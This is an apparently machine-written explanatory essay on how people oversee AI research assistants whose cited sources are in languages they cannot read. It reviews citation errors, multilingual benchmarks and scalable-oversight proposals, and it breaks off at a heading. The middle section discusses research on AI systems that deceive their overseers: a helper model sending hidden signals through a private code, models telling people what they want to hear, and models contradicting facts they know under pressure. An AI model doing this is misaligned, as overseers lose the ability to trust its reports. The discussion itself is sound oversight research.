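# Human oversight of AI answers that rest on sources in languages the overseer cannot read

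## Answers that rest on documents the reviewer cannot read

AI assistants can search the web in dozens of languages, read what they find and answer in the user's language, with links to the sources. The overseer, who decides whether anyone may rely on such an answer, often reads only one of those languages, and so can read the answer but cannot compare it with sources in the others. They must instead trust a translation, an automatic score, another model or a bilingual reviewer, who reads the languages of both the source and the answer.

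In a hypothetical case, an analyst who reads only English asks a research assistant for two pages on next season's wheat trade. The report is in good English. Its three key sentences cite news stories in Russian, Chinese and Arabic, and all three have something wrong with them.

| Sentence in the report | Cited story | What a bilingual reviewer would find there |
|---|---|---|
| Russia will extend its wheat export quota past June. | Russian | Russia will not extend the quota. |
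| Chinese importers have bought 300,000 tonnes since March. | Chinese | They have bought 3 million tonnes. |
| Egypt's state buyer is paying more than the world price. | Arabic | The buyer has opened a tender. The story gives no price. |

The table doesn't show a fourth fault, because it is something the report left out. The day after the tender opened, another Arabic paper reported that Egypt had cancelled it, but the assistant never found that story.

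### How the errors get in

The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it writes its answer from documents, whereas a plain chatbot answers from what it learned in training. It finds the documents, reads them, restates them in English, and usually attaches citations. A human then checks the answer.

Most of the measured errors arise when the chatbot searches for sources. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC News stories in six languages, including Arabic and Russian. The chatbots got 88% right. Of the 1,497 wrong answers, 38.8% came from searches that found nothing useful, and another 32.7% came from searches that found a different source on the same topic with different details. One question was about the share of Indians among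 the world's merchant mariners. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but the search found English shipping sources that gave 10–12%, and the model answered from those. Someone reading only the answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

A related problem is that agents that search for longer may not search in every language they need. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 questions designed to need searches in at least two languages other than English and Chinese. The best of ten models, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 69.7%. In 65.7% of the errors that the team could classify, the agent had not searched in every language it needed. Often it had started well but stopped too soon (37.8% of errors), or had searched in a language that held none of the evidence (22.2%).

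The error in the Chinese figure happened at the reading step. Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand, so a news story would print 3 million as 300 followed by the character for ten thousand. If a system reads that character as "thousand", 3 million tonnes become 300,000. Some systems read the original page directly, while others first put it through machine translation (MT), which is translation by software, including language models. Another model may also process the page first. In the set-up that Zeng and colleagues used, DeepSeek-V4-Flash summarised each fetched page and the agent worked from the summary.

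Languages also differ in resource level, the amount of digital text and training data that exists in them. English has the most. *Bridging Language Gaps* (Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit, 2025) puts its share of the training data at around 90% for most popular models. Fon, a language of Benin, has among the least. Russian, Chinese and Arabic are fairly well supplied, so the analyst has one of the easier cases.

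The error in the Russian sentence arose when the model restated the story. The model may have understood the story and still dropped the "not" while condensing four paragraphs into one line. Similar errors present a proposed law as enacted or credit a statement to the wrong official. In the chatbot study, misreading accounted for only 3.3% of the errors, facts attached to the wrong person or place for 4.5%, and dropped or misapplied qualifiers for 1.5%, but a model that only has to pick one of five options has little chance to make mistakes in wording. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options for one day's questions, accuracy fell from about 87% to about 71%. That drop includes errors of every kind, and a two-page report leaves more room for them than a one-line answer.

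A citation supports its sentence when the cited document contains the claim, a property researchers call citation support. The sentence about Egyptian prices links to a real story on the right subject, but the story does not contain the claim. In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) traced one way this happens. They gave research agents English questions after translating most of the supporting documents into other languages, then examined the answers in which GPT-OSS-120B had cited only wrong documents. When the evidence for each question was in a single language, about two-thirds of these failures followed searches that never found a right document, and the model cited English pages on the same topic instead. The benchmark leaves its decoy pages in English, so the bias towards English is probably stronger there than on the open web. An overseer who reads English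 but not Arabic could catch this kind of error by opening an English page, but not an Arabic one.

### What the analyst can notice

The products are designed for a reviewer who can check the sources. OpenAI's help page for its research agent, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, promises citations or source links "so you can verify the information". Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes citations that include an address, a title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. If the cited page is in Russian, that text is in Russian too, and a reviewer who doesn't know the language cannot read it.

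The reviewer can still catch some errors without reading the sources. She will notice a link that is dead or leads to an unrelated page, such as a football report. She will also notice a contradiction, such as a Russian quota that is extended on page one and exports that are unrestricted from July on page two. Because she knows the wheat trade, she will recognize a wild claim. She can also search the sources for numbers, since Chinese and Russian news sites mostly use the same digits as English ones. In this case, that check misleads her, because she finds "300" on the Chinese page and is reassured, although she cannot read what the number refers to.

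She cannot detect the lost "not", the price that is not there or the story that nobody found. Counting links will not help her much. In the chatbot study, GPT-5 cited something in 97.8% of its answers but ranked fifth of six for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited least often and ranked third. (Six models are too few to show that citing and accuracy are unrelated.) The activity history that OpenAI supplies with each report will not help much either. It might show her a long run of Arabic searches, but the agents that Zeng and colleagues tested often searched in one of the right languages and stopped before covering the rest.

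Running the three cited pages through a translator would probably show her the "not" and the missing price. The translator might well repeat the mistake with the ten thousands, particularly if the same model wrote the answer. It could not show her the cancelled tender, because she has no link to a page about it.

### Which side the overseer can read

The analyst can read the answer but not the source. A doctor who writes discharge instructions in English and has software translate them for an Arabic-speaking patient can read the source but not the translation. A manager in London who is responsible for an assistant that uses Chinese manuals to answer Arabic-speaking customers in their language can read neither the manuals nor the answers.

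Most studies of people put them in the doctor's position, and the results apply only partly to the analyst. The doctor knows what the text should say, so she can translate the Arabic back into English (backtranslation) and compare the result with her own words. The analyst has no original wording of her own to compare, and translating her English report back into Russian would give her a second text she cannot read. Both can use quality estimation, in which a program predicts how good a translation is without a human translation to compare it with. But the analyst can use it only if there is a translation to score, and her assistant may never have made one.

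AI safety researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods of supervising a model on tasks that the supervisor could not judge unaided. Their usual examples are tasks too long or too difficult for anybody to judge alone. The analyst, however, lacks only the language, and a colleague who reads Russian could check the first sentence in a minute. This makes her problem easier to study, because an experimenter can have an overseer work with a foreign source and then ask a bilingual reviewer whether she got it right.

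### From ranked lists to written reports

Cross-language search is older than the web, and for most of its history people had to read the documents it found themselves. In the 1970s Gerard Salton showed that search through a hand-made bilingual thesaurus could perform about as well as search within one language, according to *Japanese/English Cross-Language Information Retrieval*. Indexers described each document with fixed subject terms, and the system linked foreign words to those terms, so that the French *avion* led to everything under "aircraft". Galuščáková, Oard and Nair (2021), in *Cross-language Information Retrieval*, date the next phase from about 1990, when systems began to index the full text of documents. Designers then had to choose whether to translate the query, the documents or both. The system in *Applying Machine Translation to Two-Stage Cross-Language Information Retrieval*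 translates the query to search, then translates the documents it has found and ranks them again. People could also browse the translated documents.

That second use mattered because a ranked list depends on the searcher recognizing the right document. Galuščáková and colleagues point out that searchers cannot do this when they cannot read the language. They distinguish the two technologies by what each does: machine translation makes documents readable, and cross-language retrieval makes them searchable. They expected that people searching patents, medical papers or security material might pay for human translations of the documents that proved relevant. Someone who knew the language would then read each of those documents before anyone acted on it.

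Neural methods made searching across languages less dependent on translation. Current systems turn queries and documents into lists of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists whatever their language. A multilingual model can then read the original directly. NeuCLIR was a cross-language track at TREC, the long-running search evaluations of the US standards institute NIST. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the track's last year, the most effective system for Russian news used only the original documents. A system that works this way produces no English version of the source for an overseer to request.

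Systems also began to return answers and reports instead of ranked documents. For *XOR QA*, Asai, Kasai and colleagues (2020) collected 40,000 questions from native speakers of seven languages. Earlier annotators had found no answer to these questions in the speaker's own language. Systems had to return a short answer, drawing on English Wikipedia where necessary. Adding English raised the share of answerable questions in the development data from 50% to 72%, although the best system of the time scored only 18.7 out of 100 on the full task. Four years later, the NeuCLIR organisers added a pilot in which systems wrote English reports with citations to Chinese, Persian or Russian news. They explained that ranking foreign documents creates its own problem: "someone has to read all those documents!" Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues describe the successor track in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME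 Track* (2026). Each report can draw on a mix of Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian news, and assessors who read each language check the citations. The analyst's situation is almost the same, but without those assessors.

Commercial products came to work the same way. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* advertised an agent that "independently discovers, reasons about, and consolidates insights from across the web".

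### How often assistants cross languages

The vendors' documentation has little on the language of sources, so the assistant mostly chooses it. OpenAI makes the public web the default source for deep research and lets users restrict it to chosen sites, but does not mention source language. Anthropic lets developers localise results by city, region, country or time zone, but lists no setting for source language or translation. According to a third-party listing, EmpirioLabs' *Perplexity Search*, Perplexity's search service has an optional language filter limited to ten languages.

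When the user writes in another language, the AI often searches in English. Peec AI, in *ChatGPT searches in English, even when you don't*, analysed over 10 million prompts and found that ChatGPT added English searches in nearly 78% of non-English cases, from 66% for Spanish to 94% for Turkish. Peec AI sells analytics for AI search, and Search Engine Journal noted that its customers define the prompts, so they are not a sample of what ordinary people ask. Independent studies are consistent with this finding. In the BBC News study, nine of the ten sites that chatbots cited most publish mainly in English, although five of the six news services studied do not. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of AI answers to mental-health questions, counted a citation as suited to the user if the page was on a local national domain or in the user's language. Only 46.2% of citations met this standard for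 Spanish and 37.6% for Twi, a language of Ghana.

So the typical person in the analyst's position probably reads a language such as Turkish or Twi and cannot check the sources because they are in English. It is harder to say how often an English question gets an answer that rests on Russian or Arabic pages, because Peec AI's figure covers only non-English prompts. Current agents will use such pages when a question requires it. Zeng and colleagues attributed only 5.8% of the classifiable errors they recorded to agents staying in the language of the prompt or falling back on English, though their questions gave the agents little choice but to search in other languages.

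## Theoretical arguments about supervising a model in an unknown language

The wheat analyst could ask a colleague who reads Russian. In 2020 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of models on human feedback, proposed a thought experiment in which no such colleague exists. A language model is trained on large amounts of text in English and in Klingon, the alien language of *Star Trek*. No text exists in both languages, and nobody speaks both. The model still becomes fluent in each, and it could hardly predict the next word of a Klingon sentence well without learning a lot about what Klingon words mean. Christiano asked how anyone could train it to explain that meaning to an English speaker.

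Christiano did not expect perfect translations, since some Klingon words would have no English counterpart and the model would be unsure of others. A good answer might be that a word names a small animal familiar to most Klingon speakers, perhaps something like a frog. Methods for learning translation from unmatched texts already existed, but they could not be used to explain uncertainty in this way, and he saw no reason to think that they drew out everything a model had learned.

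### Why feedback and debate stall

In training from human feedback, people compare two answers, and the model learns to produce more of the kind they prefer. An English speaker who doesn't know Klingon can judge which of two explanations of a Klingon sentence is clearer or sounds more confident, but not which is right. Her choices would therefore mostly teach the model to write clearly and sound confident.

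In debate, two models argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. The method is meant to narrow the disagreement to a small point that the judge can settle, even if the whole question is beyond her. Christiano's counterexample is a dispute over the Klingon word "qapla", which one model claims means "great success" and the other claims means "minor success". This dispute is hard to break into smaller questions. The debaters could quote Klingon sentences that contain the word, but each sentence is weak evidence, so the judge would have to weigh a great many. To understand any of them, she would also need the debaters to agree on what the other words mean.

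A model might not be able to produce the evidence for what it says a word means, just as someone who speaks Spanish and English can't list all the books and conversations that taught her a word's meaning.

Christiano cared about the Klingon case because he expected the same difficulty elsewhere. Much of what a model learns from data is intuition, with no supporting argument that a person could follow. Hiring better-informed reviewers solves this only as long as some human has the knowledge. His example was a model with the intuition that a business plan will make a lot of money. Users who ignore such advice may fall behind their competitors, but if they follow it, they can judge the model only by the results.

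### A helper that explains phrases

His tentative remedy uses the one thing about Klingon that an English speaker can check, which is what word comes next in a real text. It works like this:

1. Researchers train a second model, the helper, to explain Klingon phrases in English.
2. A person who knows no Klingon sees part of a passage, reads the helper's explanations and guesses the next word.
3. Training adjusts the helper so that the person's guesses improve.
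4. The person uses the same helper to judge proposed English translations, and those judgments train the translator.

An explanation can help the person guess the next word without being true. One commenter imagined a passage that is just a list of fruit, where the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple". The helper could say that the text is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. This is false, but the person guesses correctly and training rewards the helper. Another commenter thought that wrong meanings would usually lead to wrong guesses, so the method should correct many of them, but wasn't sure it would correct enough.

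Christiano recognized a version of this problem. The scheme works only if training starts with a preference for the right sort of helper, and he had no credible way to specify that preference. Without it, the helper could be another copy of the Klingon model. He called the idea a "vague hope", though he later wrote that a crude preference might work passably for translation, because the helper mostly has to explain what terms mean.

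A contest two years later produced a similar idea and a more general objection. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) describe 197 proposals for "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it has learned. One popular proposal was to reward the reporting model when its answers helped a second AI with some task. The organisers' counterexample was a private code. When people don't know the answer to a question, the reporting model can answer arbitrarily and use its choice of answer to send information to the second AI. Consistency checks make such a code harder to use, but they don't constrain answers about matters unconnected to anything else, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. A Klingon helper could do the same by calling the speaker "angry" whenever the next word is a verb. The person guessing would soon learn to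 expect a verb after "angry", without learning anything about the speaker's mood.

Backtranslation has a similar weakness as a reward. The essay *Alignment as Translation* considers having one group translate from English into Korean and another translate back, then rewarding both if the result matches the original. A commenter discussed a version with two AIs, in which one acts on instructions in a game and the other reports what the first did. The commenter expected the first AI to write the instructions down somewhere and the second to read them out. The equivalent in translation would be to spell out the English words in Korean letters. The second group would recover the original perfectly, but most Korean readers would make little sense of the first group's text.

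### Whether honesty carries over

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), Christiano proposed an experiment that researchers could run immediately, with French in place of Klingon. The supervisors act as if they knew only English, but they have a French dictionary and a grammar book, so they can train a model to answer questions about French grammar and the literal meanings of words. They cannot check answers about tone, such as whether a writer is angry or sad. The model must still learn something about tone, because tone helps it predict the next word. The experiment tests whether a model trained to answer accurately on questions the supervisors can check will also answer accurately about tone.

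Christiano set this out as a grid. A tick means training has selected for the behaviour, and the question mark marks what the experiment would measure.

| | Grammar | Word meanings | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives plausible answers | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives accurate answers | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

Christiano guessed that his first version, which had no middle row, would fail. The middle row adds training for plausibility. An overseer who can't judge the tone of a French sentence still knows what an answer about tone looks like. If she asks whether the author is angry or sad and the model replies that *en colère* means "angry", she can mark that down because it doesn't answer the question. If the model says that a certain word suggests sadness, she can accept it as the right kind of answer without knowing whether it is true. She could also ask about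 the same expression in several contexts and penalise contradictions. After enough of this training, the model must either tell the truth or make things up very convincingly. Since it has to tell the truth about grammar and word meanings, Christiano thought that telling the truth everywhere might be the easiest thing for it to learn.

Bilingual speakers take part only at the end, to grade the answers about tone. Tone may be harder than grammar, so Christiano preferred to compare two models on the same subject, one trained on it directly and one not. He also suggested training on school-level sentences and testing on college-level ones, or supervising translation from German and Spanish and testing it on French.

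His grid has only a few columns, although machine learning usually generalises better from thousands of varied examples. He thought the real problem had few columns too: questions people can answer quickly, questions that take careful thought, questions that need a thorough analysis, and questions people never get right. Supervision would have to carry over from the first three groups to the last.

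The experiment was also meant to separate two explanations for failure. Christiano worried that models would eventually learn to tell people what they want to hear, but he didn't expect this from models of the time, such as GPT-3. If they failed the French test, the cause was probably something more ordinary that researchers could study. He put the chance of a strong positive result at "maybe ~50%".

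### The argument in the comments

One commenter very roughly estimated the chance of a negative result at above 80%. Part of the gap between the two estimates comes from different standards for success. The commenter expected the model to answer many of the tone questions correctly, and many people to be impressed. But the commenter also expected it to give more wrong answers that looked plausible than if bilingual speakers had supervised tone directly. The commenter argued that using such a model for important decisions would be irresponsible.

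They also disagreed about plausibility training. The commenter objected that it would make a model's answers plausible and its remaining errors harder to spot. Christiano replied that every additional check rules out more ways of being wrong, until only a few ways of answering would pass them all, and answering truthfully might be the easiest of these to learn. The commenter thought that far too many would be left, because a model could pass while being completely honest, coherent but often inaccurate, or anything in between. Christiano doubted that this middle ground was so large, because staying coherent under any questioning takes a great deal of understanding.

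A consistency check can guarantee that an answer is correct if the answer is fully determined by smaller facts and those facts are correct. The commenter accepted this but thought the condition rarely holds. In the wheat report, the analyst could check a total against the shipments that add up to it, provided she could trust the figure for each shipment. But nothing else in the report determines whether Russia extended its quota.

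The commenter put the chance that plausibility training would work by itself below 1%, partly because models that learn from careless raters already produce plausible errors. Christiano answered that careless raters also judge consistency carelessly, and that nobody had really tried asking many questions about the same text and comparing the answers. They agreed that failure would be evidence only against the hope that honesty carries over by itself, not against scalable oversight.

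Another commenter worried that the result would be hard to interpret. Suppose that a model trained on correct answers about tone gives coherent but wrong answers 10% of the time, and a model trained only for coherence does so 17% of the time. Training on correct answers also teaches a model about tone, so the difference might have nothing to do with honesty. Christiano said he would tentatively call this a negative result. An overseer has a simpler reason to care about the 17%, which is that she can't tell which answers are wrong.

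### Experiments on honesty beyond the checkable cases

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, ran a test similar to Christiano's. They studied reward models, which score another model's answers during training, and built 69 pairs of situations, one for training a reward model and the other for testing it. By default, the reward models favoured answers that resembled ordinary internet text and did not learn to judge whether an answer followed the instructions. For instance, models trained to judge answers to requests such as writing a healthy grocery list did poorly on a test built around common misconceptions. Techniques that read a model's internal activity did better than standard training, but the best of them led by only 8%, and it had no lead when the training and testing situations differed most. These results favour the pessimistic commenter's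 view, although models have improved a great deal since 2023 and the study did not use Christiano's plausibility training.

Later work has studied the gap between what a model has learned and what it reports. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) trained models further on a set of trivia-style questions. The models then made up more answers to questions beyond their knowledge, but a simple classifier could still identify such questions from the models' internal activity. The models had kept the information about their limits but had become worse at expressing it.

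A model under pressure may also give a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. In work from 2026, Anthropic asked models factual questions in a neutral setting, then pressured them to answer differently. Some models contradicted facts they had just stated correctly. An overseer could catch this kind of failure without knowing any foreign language by asking the same question in more than one way. This method would not catch a model that had misread the Russian story and so gave the same wrong answer every time.

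### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a different test in 2021. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than one group of people but worse than a group of experts, so that its ability is "sandwiched" between theirs. The less able group supervises the model, and the experts grade the result. In one of Cotra's examples, people fluent in both English and French would first train a translation model with their feedback. People who know only one of the languages, with at most a dictionary, would then try to train one just as good.

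Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned this into a working procedure. The non-experts keep adjusting their approach until they are convinced that the model does the task well. The experts wait until then to judge whether it does, and the researchers use the verdict to improve the method. The goal is a method that works the first time, with no expert to check it. The rules are stricter than Cotra's because non-experts may not use even reference material written by experts, which would rule out the dictionary.

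The team's own experiment relaxed the design. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One task used exam questions on specialised subjects. The other asked about a story of roughly 5,000 words that participants had five minutes to read. With the model's help, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided.

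The five-minute story task is closer to the analyst's problem than the exam questions are, because the answer is in a document that the model can read and the person mostly can't. But a participant who doubted the model could find the relevant page and read it, which the analyst can't do with a page in Arabic. The sample was also small, with 100 questions and five people for each task. The team excluded one person from each group's results because they did better than the model, and the design needs supervisors who are weaker than the model. Unaided, the excluded participants scored 84% on the exam questions, against 57% for the others, and 89% on the stories, against 49%.

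An unknown language makes a convenient test of supervision. A clever layperson can reason through an exam question in economics, but she won't get far with a page of Arabic if she can't read the script. An experimenter can find out in a minute whether someone reads Arabic. There are also many questions on which bilingual graders will rarely disagree, such as whether a story says that Russia extended its quota.

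*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) extends sandwiching to software. The non-expert is a user who asks a model to plan a program but can't say exactly what she wants or check what she gets. Success means closing the gap between her results and those of an expert supervisor. Software experts cost more than bilingual readers, and they have more room to disagree about what makes a good plan.

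### When bilingual readers exist but nobody asks them

Christiano's English speaker has no one who can read Klingon for them. The closest real case may be animal communication. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation for Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) models translation into English from the communication of animals such as whales, with no parallel texts and perhaps very little data. If a system translated a whale's calls into English, no one who understood both could grade the translation.

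Almost every human language has bilingual readers, but they may be hard to reach. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) is a plan for testing translation into Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two languages of Namibia. About 40 speakers who already work with the project will rate translations of 50 items. The organisers will mix in translations they know to be good or bad, to find out which raters are reliable. They will also add one or two outside academics if they can. The plan is careful, but 50 items can't cover everything an assistant might read in those languages.

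Other evaluations leave out people who can read the language even though they are available. The translation benchmark *M-GATE* (2026) scores models by backtranslation, with a panel of language models comparing the original English with the English translated back. To validate the panel, three professional linguists, all native English speakers, rated 300 of these English pairs, drawn from tests in 12 languages. They did not see the foreign text. Their ratings can show whether the panel judges the pairs as people do, but not whether the foreign translations were good. If a model wrote a bad Korean sentence but translated it back into the correct English, the linguists and the panel would both rate the pair highly.

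The analyst is in a similar position. Her colleague reads Russian, but a longer report might cite forty pages in six languages and be due that afternoon.

Not all of the arguments about Klingon apply to an overseer who can't read the Russian sources behind a model's English report. Christiano's point about human feedback doesn't apply to training, because a developer can pay people who read Russian and English to rate the model's answers. It does apply to the report she is reading, because nobody who reads Russian has compared it with its sources, and she can give feedback only on the English.

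Debate works better for her than for the judge of "qapla". If one model claims that the Russian story announces an extension and another claims that it rules one out, they disagree about one short word, which she can look up, relying on the bilingual people who wrote the dictionary. She can also ask the model that claims Egypt is paying above the world price to quote the sentence containing the price. A dispute about whether an official's statement is a firm promise or a polite evasion would be much harder to settle, and debate would help her with it little more than it helps the Klingon judge.

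The argument about plausibility applies almost unchanged to languages such as Russian and Arabic. Some people can read these languages, but that makes no difference if none of them checks the answers. All three faulty sentences in the wheat report are plausible, and feedback from reviewers who read only English would not train a model to stop writing sentences like them. However, someone who reads the language can discover the error later. Bilingual reviewers could also check a random sample of answers and estimate how often they are wrong, which no one could do for Klingon.

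A developer training a multilingual assistant can find plenty of raters for Russian but few for Oshindonga, and so has to hope that the honesty a model learns from the Russian raters will carry over to Oshindonga. Christiano's idea of supervising a model in German and Spanish and then testing it in French would check for the same kind of transfer on a small scale. He worried that French might make the test too easy, because the model's training data already contains many honest explanations of French and few convincing false ones. That is a problem if the aim is to learn about knowledge that no human has, but it helps an overseer whose sources are in French. It helps less when the sources are in Oshindonga or Fon, because far fewer such explanations exist for a model to learn from.

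## Experiments that change only the language of the evidence

To measure how much worse a model answers when its source is in another language, an experimenter can give it one article in several languages, ask the same question about each version and compare the answers. The content, the question and the language of the answer stay the same, so a consistent difference should come from the article's language or from flaws in its translation. Because the model is given the article, a failed search cannot be the cause.

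The wheat analyst is in nearly the same situation, with an English question, an English answer and a foreign-language source. Most multilingual tests are less useful to her because they change the language of more than one of these at once. A model that does badly on a test with Swahili texts, questions and answers may have misread the text, or understood it but written poor Swahili.

### One article in 18 languages

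Good versions of the same text are hard to find in languages as different as English and Fon. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, August 2026) used articles from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose teams of human translators work from English originals. The study used 150 articles in 18 languages, including English, Portuguese, Icelandic, Georgian, Swahili, Aymara and Fon. It tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model received a whole article with a batch of English questions and had to answer in English.

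A separate model had written questions from the English articles at six levels, from simple checks of a stated fact up to the purpose of the whole article. The main result uses the top three levels, where the reader has to draw inferences or combine several paragraphs. Each answer got a score between 0 and 1 for how many words it shared with a reference answer. The Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap is then a subtraction:

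gap = average score with English articles − average score with articles in the other languages

The average score was 0.456 with English articles, and the gap was 0.078 (95% confidence interval 0.072 to 0.084), about 17% of the English score. An answer can lose part of its score by leaving out a detail or choosing different words, so this does not mean that the models got 17% more questions wrong.

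All five models scored lower in the other languages than in English, by between 0.062 (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 0.101 (Claude Sonnet 5). Claude Sonnet 5 also had the highest score on the English articles, 0.489, so someone who chose a model by its English results would have chosen the one whose score dropped most. Its score in the other languages, about 0.388, was still slightly above the average for the five.

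Languages with fewer digital resources tended to have larger gaps. Da Silva and Eicher sorted the languages into numbered classes, with higher numbers for languages with more resources, and found a correlation of −0.594 between class and gap. With only 16 languages, the 95% interval is wide, from −0.848 to −0.138. Fon, the only language in the lowest class, had a gap of 0.104. Swahili was an exception, with a smaller gap than Portuguese, which has far more text online.

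### What the score counts

The word-overlap score, called Token-F1, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two answers. If the reference answer is "Russia will not extend the quota", an answer that drops the "not" shares five words with it, out of eleven in total, and scores 0.91. The answer "Moscow is letting it expire in June" is correct but scores 0. A lower average may therefore come from serious errors or from harmless rewording.

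Rewording probably explains part of the gap. The reference answers came from the English articles, so a model can reuse their phrases when it reads the English version but has to choose its own English words when it reads the Portuguese one. The gap for Portuguese alone was 0.061, which seems large for a language with about 250 million speakers and plenty of training data. When da Silva and Eicher measured the other languages against Portuguese, the average gap shrank to 0.016, with an interval of 0.013 to 0.020. This is a better estimate of the extra loss in languages with fewer resources, since a model has to choose its own English words whether it reads Portuguese or Fon. It leaves out any real difficulty the models had with Portuguese.

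The same problem affects the most surprising result, which is that models struggled more with the plain facts in a foreign text than with its deeper meaning. The gap was 0.242 for literal extraction, 0.126 for questions that needed a local inference, and 0.044 for questions about the article's purpose. Answers to the literal questions are phrases taken from the article, so reading the English version helps most with the wording of those answers. Other possible causes are that a date or a name can depend on one word, and that a model can often work out an article's purpose from the parts it understood, or even from the question. The analyst's questions about quotas, tonnes and prices are all literal, so she would want to know which explanation is right.

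The gap was also larger, at 0.152, on questions that the publishers had written for their own readers, so it is unlikely to be just a quirk of machine-written questions. But most of the publishers' questions ask about a particular paragraph, so the result may be another sign that the gap is largest on questions about details.

Da Silva and Eicher report that the gap remained when they used scores designed to compare meaning, although these scores penalized rewording less. After removing careless raters, they also had 177 native English speakers judge the models' English answers against English reference answers, which required no other language. When raters chose between two answers by the same model to the same question, they preferred the one based on the better-resourced language in 61.6% of 138 clear choices. However, they hardly agreed with one another when rating single answers. Their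 agreement on whether an answer was adequate was 0.072, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, far below the study's threshold of 0.67. The human judgments therefore support the direction of the gap but can't confirm its size.

A small control gives better evidence that the models had trouble reading. Four of the models answered 36 of the questions without an article and scored 0.285 on average, using general knowledge and hints in the questions. The English article raised that score by 0.147, the Portuguese article by 0.087, the Aymara article by 0.026 and the Fon article by 0.006. If wording were the whole problem, the Fon article should have helped about as much as the Portuguese one. The sample is small and the study gives no confidence intervals for this part, but the Fon figure is striking. An overseer would see a fluent English answer with a link to an article that had contributed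 almost nothing to it.

Two further checks gave similar results. On FLORES-200, a standard collection of texts for testing translation, three of the models had a gap of 0.136 on somewhat easier questions, and the largest losses were again in Fon, Aymara and Ayacucho Quechua. On a subset of 40 articles, the gap grew from 0.118 to 0.146 when the models received only the paragraphs that contained the answers, so finding the right place in a long text was not their main difficulty.

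Da Silva and Eicher had two language models label 2,000 pairs of answers, one from the English article and one from a translation, to find out what went wrong in individual answers. They chose the pairs to include many likely losses. One model judged that in 246 pairs the answer from the English article was correct but the answer from the translation was incomplete. In another 102, the answer from the translation added a claim that the article did not support, and in 25 it contradicted the article. The two models agreed only moderately, so the exact counts deserve little weight. If the pattern is right, the most common fault is missing information, which is hard to notice for a reader who sees only the answer. The unsupported sentence about Egyptian wheat prices would be an example of an added claim, and the lost "not" an example of a contradiction, the rarest fault.

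### Choosing which document to cite

An AI research assistant usually has to choose which of several documents to cite. Researchers call a model's tendency to favour documents in some languages over others language preference. It is hard to measure because the English documents may simply be better. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026) removed that difficulty in *Linguistic Nepotism* by using translations of the same documents.

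They started with 270 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, such as how a phone's fingerprint lock works. Each question came with a few relevant English web pages. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short report on each question with a citation after each sentence, and the team kept 792 sentences whose citations passed two automatic checks. The test works on one sentence at a time:

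1. The model receives the question, the numbered documents and the finished sentence, followed by an opening bracket.
2. The team looks at which token (a word or piece of a word) the model rates most likely to come next. It should be the number of the right document.
3. The team replaces that one document with a version by Google Translate in another language, leaves the rest in English and repeats the test.

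Citation accuracy for a language is the share of sentences for which the model's first choice is the right number:

Acc(language) = sentences with the right number as first choice ÷ all sentences

Δ(language) = Acc(language) − Acc(English)

Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, cited the right document 85.9% of the time when that document was in English and 67.3% when it was in Swahili. Changing the language of that one document therefore lowered accuracy by 18.6 percentage points, or about 147 fewer correct citations across 792 sentences. All six models in the study did best with English. On average, accuracy fell by about 8 points for Spanish and 24 for Swahili. The largest drop was 37.6 points, for Swahili in Aya23 8B, a small model that doesn't officially support the language.

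A drop like this could occur because the model favours the English documents or because it has trouble recognising that a Swahili page supports an English sentence. To help separate these causes, the team ran another version of the test in which all the documents were in the same foreign language and only the question and the sentence stayed in English. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were as follows.

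| Language of the right document | Accuracy, other documents in English | Accuracy, other documents in the same language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| French | 77.4% | 80.6% |
| Spanish | 76.0% | 80.3% |
| Russian | 74.5% | 78.5% |
| Chinese | 74.1% | 75.7% |
| Korean | 69.2% | 75.9% |
| Bengali | 68.8% | 78.6% |
| Arabic | 67.3% | 77.4% |
| Swahili | 67.3% | 76.3% |

When there were no English documents, the model recovered about half of its loss in Arabic and Swahili but very little in Chinese. The remaining shortfall seems more likely to come from difficulty in matching the sentence to the text, because a model can't prefer an English document when there isn't one. Ki and colleagues instead treat it as a sign that the preference for English persists. For this model, both preference and difficulty seem to contribute to the Arabic result, while the Chinese result seems to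 come mostly from difficulty.

The test also starts from a correct sentence that is already written. It measures which document is credited for that sentence, but does not measure whether a model would have written a true sentence from the Arabic version. The team partly addressed this gap with a separate method that estimates how much each passage influenced the model's output. Passages from the right document had more influence when that document was in English.

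### The language of the question

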